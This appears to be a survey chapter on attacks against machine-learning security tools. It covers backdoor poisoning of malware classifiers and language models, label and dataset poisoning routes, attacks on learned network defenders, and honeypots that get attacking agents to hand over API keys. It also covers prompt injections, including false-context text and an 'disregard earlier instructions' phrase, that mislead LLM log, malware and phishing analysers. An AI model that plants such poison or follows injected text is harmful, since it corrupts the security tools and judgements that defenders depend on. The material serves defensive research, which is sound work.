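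### Planting a backdoor

In a clean-label attack, the attacker plants a backdoor by adding the trigger to benign files that keep their correct label. In a linear model, training then gives the trigger's features negative weights. If ten such features each get a weight of −0.6, adding all ten to a malicious file lowers its score by 6, so a file that was 5 above the threshold is classified as benign. A tree can split on the trigger's features and send files that have them to a benign leaf. A neural network can learn to associate the whole combination of features with benign files.

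In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues chose their triggers with SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature value pushes a model towards a verdict. They attacked boosted trees and a neural network trained on 600,000 Windows programs. When the attacker could set any feature, 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and an eight-feature trigger let more than 97% of the malware carrying the trigger evade the boosted trees. The neural network needed a larger trigger, with about 95% evading it at 32 features and about 99% at 128.

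These rates fell when the team used only the 17 features that their software could change in real programs. The table compares a trigger built from rare feature values with one built from combinations common in harmless files. The filter is an isolation forest, which flags examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

| Model | Trigger | Marked malware that passed | Poisoned files the filter removed | Passed after filtering and retraining |
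|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Rare values | 40.7% | 6,000 of 6,000 | 0.8% |
| Boosted trees | Common combination | 16.8% | 204 of 6,000 | 16.3% |
| Neural network | Rare values | 59.0% | 6,000 of 6,000 | Almost none |
| Neural network | Common combination | 15.4% | 175 of 6,000 | 19.7% |

The attacker had to choose between a strong backdoor that the filter removed and a weak one that it mostly missed. Severi and colleagues made detection easier by running the filter on just the 32 most important features, assuming the defender knew that the attacker would target these. On the full feature set, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. The filter also removed 3% to 5% of the legitimate harmless files.

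Some malware stopped working once it was marked. The team estimated that an attacker could use 47% of the malware samples. If whether a sample works is unrelated to whether it is detected, even the unfiltered 40.7% success rate against the trees would leave about a fifth of samples both working and undetected. On other file types, poisoning 1.5% of the training data got 79% of marked PDFs past a random forest, and poisoning 2% got 57% of marked Android malware past a linear model.

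Later research has tried to make each poisoned file more effective. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked neural networks that read raw bytes and that vendors update by fine-tuning on new samples. Such a network learns little from a trigger added to an ordinary harmless file, because the rest of the file already looks harmless. Xin and colleagues therefore altered harmless programs until the detector rated them suspicious, then added the trigger, so that the network would learn to associate the trigger with the "benign" label. This worked better than adding the trigger alone, especially when only a small share of the training data was poisoned. The attacker must be able to query the detector for scores before the update.

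*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines the same trade-off between effectiveness and detectability that Severi and colleagues found, and treats the choice of trigger values as a separate design decision. Random forests are also vulnerable to backdoors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which used small images, a random forest had the highest accuracy on inputs without the trigger, but the trigger still worked every time, or almost every time.

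Network intrusion detectors are harder to poison, because their training data does not have to come from a public upload site. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) assumes an attacker who can insert a trigger into traffic records and flip their labels. It suggests that the attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a site such as Kaggle or bribe the people who label the data.

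### Getting poison into the data

Severi and colleagues thought an attacker could not control the labels, since independent antivirus engines assign them. Lan and colleagues got harmless apps labeled malicious by hiding a tiny, well-known malicious file in the resource folder, which common feature extractors ignore. VirusTotal flagged all 160 apps they uploaded, with an average of 13 of 62 engines flagging each one. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had repackaged without the file, and no engine flagged any of them.

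Yang and colleagues worked in both directions. To make malware look harmless, they overwrote part of a file, checked whether the antivirus engine still flagged it, and kept halving the search area until they found a byte that affected the verdict. This takes about 20 queries for a one-megabyte file, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. Changing at most 20 such bytes flipped the verdict for an average of 91% of malware samples across 13 engines, each tested separately.

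The attack was less effective against VirusTotal, where altered malware still set off 29 engines on average, down from 52, which would normally still earn it a "malicious" label. Adding bytes from malware to harmless programs raised their detections from zero to about 26. The attack can therefore get harmless software labeled malicious on the real platform, but Yang and colleagues got malware labeled harmless only with their own 13 engines. They also added the poison to the training data themselves, whereas a real dataset builder might remove duplicates, check where files came from, or rescan them later.

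In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could gain access to training data. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. The team calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

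The researchers trained a model on a local copy of the dataset in which they had replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified the chosen picture 60% of the time, and a similar attack made a safety filter reject chosen pictures more than 90% of the time. These attacks need images with suitable captions, which limits the choice of domains, so the tests allowed a budget of $1,000. The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no false images and found no sign that anyone else had.

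Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit a page just before the snapshot, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and they expect bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

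### Counts and shares

Researchers usually report poison as a share of the training data, which can be misleading when datasets differ in size. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to do so, but 100 were not.

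Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so the poisoned shares were

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}} = 0.0035\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} = 0.00016\%.$$

If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would also have needed 0.0035%, or about 5,400 documents. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data, or about 155,000 documents of this length. An attacker's work depends on the number of documents, and a larger dataset offers more places to put them.

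The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But the backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted early in training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Estimates of how many files an attacker must poison to compromise a malware detector vary widely depending on whether they assume a fixed share of the training set or a fixed number of files. Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 of 600,000 files, or 1%. For a vendor that trains on 100 million files, the same share would be a million files, which someone would probably notice, while the same number would be only 0.006% of the training set. Severi and colleagues used one size of training set, so their results don't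 show which estimate is better.

The answer may depend on the attacker's aim. To lower overall accuracy, poisoned examples must outweigh clean ones throughout the data, so their share should matter. Lan and colleagues' results fit this, although their small-sample figures are noisy. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, eight mislabelled apps among 800 lowered the linear model's detection rate by about six points, while 328 among 32,000 lowered it by about three. A backdoor or a single target occupies a small region of the feature space with few clean examples, so adding clean files elsewhere does little to dilute the poison there.

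Percentages can also make an attack on many targets look smaller than it is. Yang and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 0.06% per target, but they added 6,000 files for all 60 targets, or 3.7% of the training data. They also tested single targets, and 100 falsely labeled copies of the WannaCry ransomware were enough to make all eight detectors classify the original as benign.

### Filters and adaptive poisoners

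Filters that look for unusual examples have trouble with poison that resembles ordinary data. Yang and colleagues tried six defences, and their attack still succeeded 82% to 87% of the time when all 13 engines supplied the labels. Most of the defences removed the 5% of each class that they ranked as most suspicious, enough to catch all the poison if the rankings had been correct.

One of the six, deep partition aggregation, can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned files won't change its verdict. It divides the training files among several models and takes a vote. Each poisoned file affects only one model, so if five models agree, two poisoned files cannot change the verdict. Yang and colleagues used five models against 100 copies per target, far more than the guarantee covers. A guarantee against 100 poisoned files would require at least 201 models in full agreement, each trained on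 about 0.5% of the data.

Lan and colleagues tested a filter that compares each file's label with those of its nearest neighbours. The filter fails when the neighbours are other poisoned copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, it did almost nothing to protect TikTok. At 0.1%, the strongest version stopped the attack on boosted trees but cut malware detection from 86.8% to 69.3%.

*Gray-Box Poisoning* reports a filter that stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered poisoned files before training. The most damaging files had only two small additions, so they were not in that group. The filter also rejected 15.5% of the clean data.

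None of these filters was tested against an attacker who had redesigned the poison to beat it. The closest case is the common-combination trigger, which Severi and colleagues designed to blend in with harmless files. It got past the filter that had caught every file with a rare-value trigger. Yang and colleagues suggest limiting how many near-identical files enter the training data, which would restrict attacks that use 100 copies of one program. An attacker could respond by making the copies less alike, but they would then resemble the target less and might be less effective.

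Defenders can check the source of the data instead of trying to recognise poison. If a dataset lists a cryptographic hash for each picture, anyone downloading the pictures can reject those that have changed. Carlini and colleagues found that this also rejects many pictures with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, they proposed holding each snapshot for a day so that it can include volunteers' corrections. They estimated that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes, although an attacker could choose pages that few people watch.

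## Experiments on agents that act in networks

Unlike a malware detector, which only judges the files it receives, an agent that acts in a network also decides where to look next. One misleading observation can therefore change what it sees afterwards. An attacker can exploit this by changing the network the agent explores, without altering the model or its stored training data.

### A network mapper led to decoys

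Lawrence Livermore's 2021 feasibility study examined an agent in a network mapper, a tool that finds the machines on a network and the services they run. The agent used reinforcement learning to recommend where the mapper should look next. In scripted trials, Colon attacked the agent with published techniques and measured the quality of its recommendations. Poisoned data and manipulated rewards reduced the tool's effectiveness by up to 50%. Crafted inputs let the attacker choose the mapper's targets and divert it from the real network to low-value honeypots.

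The public summary does not explain how the attack changed the rewards, but a simple case shows why a false reward can redirect a mapper. Suppose the mapper keeps an estimate $V$ of how many new services it will find each time it scans a group of machines. After every scan it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the number it has just found, $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V).$$

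Let $\alpha$ be 0.1. Scanning the real servers usually turns up three new services and scanning the honeypots turns up one, so the mapper prefers the servers. If the attacker makes the honeypots advertise six new fake services at every scan, the estimate for the honeypots after $n$ scans is $6-5\times0.9^n$. At the fifth scan, this exceeds the servers' estimate of 3, and the mapper prefers the honeypots from then on. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also count the rewards they expect later, so a false reward can also raise the estimates for the steps that lead to it.

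Crafted inputs can mislead a trained mapper. If it has learned that machines with an open database port are worth examining, a decoy with that port open will attract it.

Colon writes that the study improved the understanding of "many classes of important machine learning models", but the public summary describes only one system. A single success shows only that this system could be misled under the test conditions. The summary omits the number of trials, the limits on what the attacker could do, and the mapper's score before the attack. Without that score, the 50% reduction could mean that the mapper went from finding 90% of the machines to 45%, or from 20% to 10%. Since 50% was the largest reduction, the typical one may have been much smaller.

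Some of these attacks don't apply to other classes of model. A random forest that labels files, for example, has no reward to manipulate and doesn't choose which file comes next. The study is better evidence about agents that learn from the machines they contact. For those agents, it matters a great deal whether the attacker changed the rewards directly or only changed what the mapper found.

### A defender that faced a deceptive attacker

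In *Network Defense is Not a Game*, researchers at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, and the National Security Agency argue that direct changes are unrealistic in network defence (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021). An attacker would have to tamper with network traffic and computers' logs, which ordinary protections such as encryption can prevent. They consider it more realistic for attackers to change their own behaviour, so that accurate records mislead the defender. However, encryption wouldn't stop an attacker who already controls a machine from forging that machine's reports, so direct tampering can't be ruled out.

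The experiment simulated a network of ten machines, from which an attacker tried to steal a valuable file. The defender saw counts of events such as file transfers, logins, scans and failed requests. It could isolate a machine or move it to another network, including a decoy network with a fake copy of the file. The defender received a higher reward for trapping the attacker in the decoy network than for isolating the attacker's machine, and it lost points for disturbing uninvolved machines.

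The team trained defenders with three algorithms and several learning rates, for about 120,000 simulated attacks. Some learned to let the attacker steal a fake file, but others let it take the real one most of the time, even though the attacker made no attempt to deceive them.

The attacker then mixed in actions that ordinary users also take, without falsifying any labels, logs or rewards. The defender, trained with an algorithm also used against the ordinary attacker, failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker usually got the real file. A likely explanation is that the extra actions made the attacker's event counts resemble those of a busy employee. If so, more training on the same counts would not have helped much, and the defender would have needed other information, such as the order of the events.

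The evidence covers only one kind of theft on one small network, and Molina-Markham and colleagues describe the result as initial. A poor choice of learning rate could also cause a defender to fail, so measuring how much of the failure came from the deception would take many training runs.

### An attacker trained against each defender

Most studies of learned network defenders use an attacker that follows a fixed script. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate attacker against each of five defenders. Four defended a simulated military network in CAGE 4, a simulator from a competition for learned defenders. The fifth defended a 15-machine network, resembling a company's, in a simulator called CyberWheel.

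The scripted attacker in CAGE 4 records how far it has got with each machine, for example whether it has scanned it or gained full control. It picks its next action at random, with fixed probabilities for each state. Trident uses language models to rewrite these choices. One model summarises the log of an earlier attack, a second (the planner) writes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into Python code. The third model gets up to three attempts to produce code that runs. The code directs the attacker for a whole episode, which lasts 500 steps in CAGE 4.

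The planner is the only part that learns. It is a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. In CAGE 4 it can change which machine the attacker targets, what the attacker is likely to do there and how the attacker interprets its observations. The simulator still carries out each action, so the planner doesn't produce new ways to break into a machine.

A program scores each strategy from the log of the attack. In CAGE 4, the planner earns 0.3 points each time the attacker gains full control of a machine, 0.2 for each successful disruption of a target and 0.1 for each ordinary user account, with a bonus for speed. It loses 0.1 for each failed exploit. Code that still crashes after the repair attempts scores −5. The planner also loses 10 points each time its code tries to read information hidden from the attacker, such as which machines are decoys.

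For each log, the planner writes eight strategies, and training compares their scores $r_i$ with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}.$$

If the eight scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a strategy that scores 16 gets $A_i=1.5$, and training makes the planner more likely to write strategies like it. A strategy that scores 6 gets $A_i=-1$, and strategies like it become less likely.

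The table shows each defender's average return, or total reward per episode. Returns in CAGE 4 are penalties, so more negative numbers are worse. KEEP represents the network as a graph, H-MARL3 and H-MARL4 are versions of a hierarchical defender, and MARL is a simpler team of agents that each learn from their own observations. The last column gives returns against an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a language model.

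| Defender | Scripted attacker | Trident | Points lost | Reported loss | Attacker without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP (CAGE 4) | −202 | −2,084 | 1,881 | 930% | −311 |
| H-MARL3 (CAGE 4) | −133 | −850 | 717 | 541% | −272 |
| H-MARL4 (CAGE 4) | −941 | −2,242 | 1,301 | 138% | −315 |
| MARL (CAGE 4) | −171 | −1,717 | 1,546 | 903% | −262 |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | 36 | 4,539 | 99% | −66 |

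Masukawa and colleagues report an average loss of 628% for the four CAGE 4 defenders. Each percentage divides the points lost by the defender's original return. For KEEP, this is

$$\frac{2{,}083.68-202.34}{202.34} = 9.30,$$

or 930%. The figure is so large mainly because KEEP started close to zero. H-MARL4 lost almost twice as many points as H-MARL3, but its percentage is only a quarter as large because it was already doing badly against the scripted attacker. Averaging the returns before calculating the percentage gives a loss of 376% instead of 628%.

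The zero point of the scores is also arbitrary. If the simulator gave every defender a bonus of 1,000 points per episode, KEEP's loss would be 236%, although nothing on the network would have changed. The number of points lost is easier to interpret. For comparison, a CAGE 4 defender that does nothing scores about −6,593 against the scripted attacker. KEEP scored far higher than that under Trident's attack, which is stronger than the scripted one.

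The 99% loss in CyberWheel means something different because the defender there earns points when the attacker wastes effort on decoys. In an early test without a penalty for hitting decoys, both sides' rewards rose together, since the simulator rewards both when the attacker hits a decoy. With the penalty, the planner wrote code that gives up on a machine after repeated failures. Much of the defender's loss may therefore come from the attacker wasting less effort on decoys, and the figure doesn't show how many real servers the attacker disrupted.

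The attacker without a language model did slightly better than Trident in CyberWheel. In CAGE 4 it did far less damage, despite training for more than three times as many simulated steps, and H-MARL4 scored better against it than against the script. Training the planner mattered too, because the same language model without training caused an average loss of 183% in CAGE 4. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, caused only 49%, but the team had developed its prompts around the smaller model. This comparison is weak evidence about the models available in late 2026.

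Attacks can also do more damage than Trident's main results show. When the coding model had only one attempt, three training runs against H-MARL3 ended at −646, −741 and −1,358, and the last did much more damage than the −850 in the main results.

### What the scores measure

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the simulator and reran the released versions of KEEP and H-MARL3, which they call H-MARL Expert. They also wrote an attacker by hand, changing some of the settings that Trident's planner changes, but without a language model or automated search. This attacker tries sooner for full control of a machine and keeps returning to machines it already controls. KEEP scored −1,116 against it, and H-MARL Expert scored −843.

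H-MARL Expert scored almost the same against the hand-written attacker as against Trident's trained attacker. KEEP lost about twice as many points to Trident as to the hand-written attacker, but Masukawa and colleagues tested a copy of KEEP that they had retrained. The audit therefore supports the main conclusion of *Trident*, that these defenders can fail badly when the attacker's habits change. It also shows that a person who understands the simulator can cause much of the damage by changing a few probabilities.

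Other results of the audit make the scores harder to trust. A CAGE 4 defender can wipe a machine and restore it from a clean copy. The simulator deducts one point each time the defender orders a restore, but the reward tables in the simulator's documentation don't list this penalty. A restore takes five steps, during which the simulator ignores any new order to the same agent but still deducts a point if that order is another restore.

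The H-MARL Expert defender normally waits until an agent is free. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, the defender sent about 146 useless restore orders per episode. The actions carried out on the network were identical at every step of all 100 episodes, so the defender protected the network exactly as well as before, but its average score fell from −136 to −282. That is a 107% loss by the measure used to calculate Trident's 628%.

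The charge can't account for most of the damage in the attack experiments. Under the hand-written attacker, it made up about 7% of KEEP's loss and 5% of H-MARL Expert's. It matters more in comparisons of defenders under the scripted attacker, where it accounts for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

Chance also affects the scores, because KEEP samples its actions from learned probabilities and the official evaluation doesn't fix these random choices. The choices accounted for about 89% of the variation in KEEP's results between episodes. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is more than the 4.65 points separating the top two entries on the competition's leaderboard. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score fell from −187 to −552. That drop is larger than the one the attacker without a language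 model caused, so a study has to state whether the defender sampled its actions or always took the most probable one.

Retraining adds more variation. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times, using a repaired version of its released training program and a different random seed each time, its scores ranged from −190 to −317. Trident's losses of 717 to 1,881 points are far outside this range, but they were measured on particular trained copies. The settings stored with the retrained KEEP in Trident's public files also differ from those in the paper, and Rice and colleagues do not know whether that copy produced the published results.

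A simulator's score can also miss a break-in completely. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, note that attacker and defender usually act one after the other within each step, and the simulator calculates the reward at the end. Suppose the attacker already controls two machines and takes a third, and the defender restores one in the same step. The reward then reflects only two compromised machines, although a real attacker might have copied files from the third. Bates and colleagues instead count the larger of the numbers during and at the end of the step:

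$$\text{Score}(t) = \max(m_t^{\text{intra}},\,m_t^{\text{end}}) = \max(3,2) = 3.$$

They used this score to compare defenders trained with different rewards, with 25 training runs for each setting. In simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines, defenders trained with a simple reward did best on average: they received one point when no machine was compromised, minus one when all were, and zero otherwise. They outperformed defenders trained with detailed penalties for individual machines and actions. An attack that succeeds against a defender with a complicated reward may therefore exploit the developers' choice of reward rather than a general weakness of reinforcement learning.

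Methodological problems are common in research on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity. *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 methodological pitfalls. Two reviewers assessed each paper separately and agreed on 81.5% of the judgements before discussing the rest. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, counting partial cases. For example, 47 papers (71%) did not fully show that training had settled on a stable policy. Of these, 28 gave no evidence and 19 gave some.

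Two-thirds of the papers did not properly examine how results vary between training runs. The reviewers ran their own tests on a simulated network, with 20 runs per setting, and found that changing a single training setting could drastically alter a defender's performance. They recommend at least five training runs. Masukawa and colleagues report three, but they describe their training settings in detail.

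McFadden and colleagues also tested an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in websites. It found 75% of the vulnerabilities when its input grouped several kinds of web page element together and 85% when its input distinguished them. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the true improvement may be smaller.

The review excluded teams of learning agents, so it doesn't cover the CAGE 4 defenders. Its findings still affect how much an attack on any learned agent can show. If a defender's training never converged, or its developers published an unlucky training run, a successful attack may show little more than that the defender was poorly trained.

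### From a simulator to a real network

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that uses reinforcement learning to choose its responses. Nearly all the evidence on such defenders comes from simulators and small test networks, because nobody can let an agent learn by trial and error during real intrusions.

Trident's attackers had advantages that a real attacker would rarely have. For each CAGE 4 defender, the planner's training took

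$$150 \times 2 \times 8 = 2{,}400$$

simulated attacks: 150 updates, each with two logs and eight strategies per log. The defender stayed the same throughout and nobody investigated the failed attempts. On a live network, even a few dozen attempts might lead staff to block the attacker or change the defence. To train in private, the attacker would need a copy of the defender and a good simulation of the victim's network. Masukawa and colleagues don't report whether an attacker trained against one defender also works against another, which would show how much an attacker could do without such a copy.

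The simulated actions are also simpler than real ones. Exploiting a service in CAGE 4 is a single command that takes four steps, whereas a real intruder needs an exploit that works on that version of the software. Similarly, changing a malware detector's feature values is simpler than changing a working program. The simplification can make a real attack look easier than it is, but it can also make one look harder, because a real intruder isn't limited to the simulation's nine actions.

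For these reasons, a loss of 1,881 points can't be converted into a number of compromised machines or a chance of being hacked. It is more useful to compare scores within one simulator, keeping the defender and the network the same and changing only the attacker. A large drop in score then shows that the defender had learned to handle one attacker's behavior rather than attacks in general. If a defender can't cope with new behavior in a simplified network, that result gives no reason to expect it to cope in a real one.

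### Decoys against language-model attackers

Attackers can now use agents too. An autonomous penetration testing agent uses a language model to look for ways into a system, run hacking tools and plan its next step from the results. Like Livermore's mapper, it depends on what the machines it scans send back, and a defender can exploit that dependence.

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a honeypot for agents inside a web application, at an address that ordinary users have no reason to visit but an agent is likely to find. A language model writes the honeypot's replies, basing them on the real application's behaviour so that they are believable. The first replies contain small signs of a weakness. If the agent keeps probing, it is told that access requires an API key, a secret code that lets a program use an online service. Some agents then fetch the API key for their own language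 model and send it to the defender.

The team tested eight publicly available agents, each with two language models and three runs per model, or 48 runs under each defence. A separate part of the application had a real vulnerability, and an attack succeeded if the agent used that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Keys captured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 | – |
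| Decoy with a fixed reply | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Changing replies, key request after three contacts | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

AgentTrap lowered the attack success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%. Two of the eight agents, CAI and PentestAgent, accounted for six of the eight prevented attacks and all nine captured keys. For the other six agents, successful attacks fell only from 35 to 33 out of 36. Because results differed this much between agents, the 48 runs are weaker evidence about agents in general than a sample of 48 different agents would be.

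CAI and PentestAgent gave up their keys in all six runs with the smaller of two DeepSeek models, but in only three of six with the larger one. In at least two of those three runs, the agent also exploited the real vulnerability, so losing the key did not always stop it.

Three other agents, all using Claude models, recognised the request as an attempt to steal a key and refused. An agent called Strix had a simpler protection because its hacking tools ran in an isolated environment with no access to the key. It couldn't have handed the key over even if the model had been fooled. The same precaution makes sense for defenders' own agents, which may also read hostile text.

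Wang and colleagues tested most of these agents without special instructions about decoys. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, studied the effect of telling an attacking agent how to recognise decoys. They built their own agent and ran it with three language models on eleven network set-ups, producing 1,544 attack reports. Two versions of the agent had the same tools and targets, but one received only ordinary instructions, while the other also received a list of known signs of honeypots and a rule for using them.

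The version with ordinary instructions identified 19% of the honeypots, and the informed version identified 97%. For services that imitate industrial equipment, the rates were 11% and 97%. The informed version mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. Both versions encountered the telltale signs about equally often, so the uninformed version usually had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

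Cordeiro and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in five apparent industrial devices on the internet are honeypots or otherwise anomalous. For a rough calculation, suppose 200 of 1,000 devices are honeypots and the measured rates hold for all of them. The informed agent would flag 194 of the honeypots and only about six of the 800 real devices, so an attacker could skip every flagged device and lose almost no real targets. The uninformed agent would recognise only 22 of the honeypots.

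People have responded to warnings about decoys differently from the informed agent. In a study of 130 professional security testers that Cordeiro and colleagues cite, participants who knew that there might be decoys made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't tell which systems were fake. But those testers received only a general warning, whereas the agent received specific signs to check. The studies also measured different outcomes, namely recognising a honeypot and completing an attack.

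The 97% applies to honeypots that can be recognised by published signs. The experiment used open-source programs such as Cowrie, which imitates a remote login service, and Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers. Operators can remove a known sign by updating or reconfiguring the software, but many don't. One internet-wide study cited in *Rouxii* found 7,605 honeypots that could be identified with a single message, and 27% of them had not been updated for 31 months. A recognised honeypot can also be attacked. Cordeiro and colleagues disabled one and made another report false information, and they notified the maintainers of both.

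A honeypot built into a particular application is probably harder to recognise from a list of published signs. AgentTrap has not been tested against an agent with instructions as specific as Rouxii's. CAI had a general instruction to check replies for malicious content, but it still disclosed its key in five of six runs because the request looked like an ordinary step in the attack.

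## Tests of language models that read hostile text

AgentTrap's decoys worked because an attacking agent reads whatever a server sends back. Language models that do security work for defenders have the same weakness, because they also read text that an attacker may have written. For example, an assistant that triages alerts reads log entries, and a phishing detector reads web pages.

Prompt injection is a form of evasion, not poisoning, in which an attacker puts text into a model's input to make the model do what the attacker wants. In a direct attack, the user types the text. In an indirect attack, which is the usual case for security tools, the text is in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf.

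An attacker can sometimes get hostile text in front of the model with no extra effort. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a web server logs the address a visitor requests and any username the visitor tries, both of which the visitor chooses. One request can therefore carry both an attack on the server and a message for the model that later reads the log.

Language models take in instructions and data through a single channel. Operating systems mark some areas of memory as data that the processor must never execute, but language models have no widely adopted equivalent, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Training can make a model more likely to follow the developer's instructions, but it doesn't enforce a separation between instructions and data.

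Hostile text can also mislead a model without giving it any command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. A malware analyst's assistant is useful only if its decisions depend on the untrusted text it reads, so that influence can't simply be removed. The paper instead proposes that the model's decisions should ignore any manipulation that is irrelevant to the user's task. This requirement is hard to apply to malware, because a false account of a program's purpose is highly relevant to whether the program is malicious.

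### Logs, programs and web pages

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on labelling security log entries, summarising them and recommending responses. Each test used 200 synthetic entries, including 120 malicious ones that each carried a prompt injection. The tests covered four kinds of injection and four levels of defence. Direct commands to disregard earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious entry benign, and commands disguised as encoded text failed on all three tasks. False claims of authority and text that imitated the log's own formatting succeeded much more often.

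The success rate averaged over all jobs and injections was 26.6% without a defence and 11.8% with the best defence. These averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because they include injections that an informed attacker would not use. The table gives the success rate of the most effective injection in each case.

| Defence | Labelling | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
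| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields tagged as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and a fixed set of outputs | 33% | 38% | 20% |

With 120 entries per test, differences of less than about nine percentage points could be due to chance. Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, since a summary can leave out the attack without calling the entry benign. The success rates cover only malicious entries, so they don't show whether the defences caused false alarms.

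Malware analysis has the same problem, because a program's file contains text that its author wrote. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to malicious Windows programs, giving a false but coherent explanation of each program's purpose. The programs never execute this text. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 original files as malicious, but it classified 30 of those 35 as benign after the explanation was added. When the added text gave the model explicit commands instead, none of the 35 classifications changed to benign.

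GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never classified any of the 35 altered files as benign. However, GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them below "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 below it, which could move those files down an analyst's queue. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT-5.5 Pro had already rated nine of its 25 "suspicious" before the attack. The attack therefore downgraded at most 16 files for that model.

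A stricter prompt told Gemini to treat everything written in the file as an unverified claim. In a rerun, this cut the number of benign verdicts from 29 to 15 out of 35. All 50 test files were malicious, so the study doesn't show how many harmless programs the stricter prompt would flag.

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, measured false alarms. They gave four models the code, address and screenshot of phishing pages, first with a short prompt and then with a defence called InjectDefuser. The defence marks page content as untrusted, lists the genuine web domains of well-known brands, and checks that the answer has the right format. The models recognised every phishing page before prompt injections were added. The table covers 225 pages made from 25 real phishing sites, and 250 harmless, little-visited sites.

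| Model | Attack success, short prompt | Attack success, defended | False alarms, short prompt | False alarms, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defence caused no extra false alarms with GPT-5. Gemma 3, the smallest of the four models, became safer mostly because it flagged more sites of every kind, and it wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless sites, too many for it to be much use. On a separate set of 2,000 artificial pages, only 0.3% of injections succeeded against GPT-5 with the defence. The higher figure on real sites may partly reflect the choice of injections, since that test used three techniques and the artificial pages used five.

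Koide and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the model refuses to answer or returns a malformed answer. A company could detect some of these attacks by treating a missing answer as suspicious. That wouldn't help with the most effective technique, a false claim that the page had an innocent purpose such as training. It worked on GPT-5 58.3% of the time with the short prompt and on Grok 4 Fast 97.3% of the time.

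False context was a serious threat in all three studies, and in the log and malware tests it worked much better than plain commands. Developers have trained models to reject obvious commands in untrusted text, but a model that rejects every such command can still base its answer on false information.

### Comparison with conventional detectors

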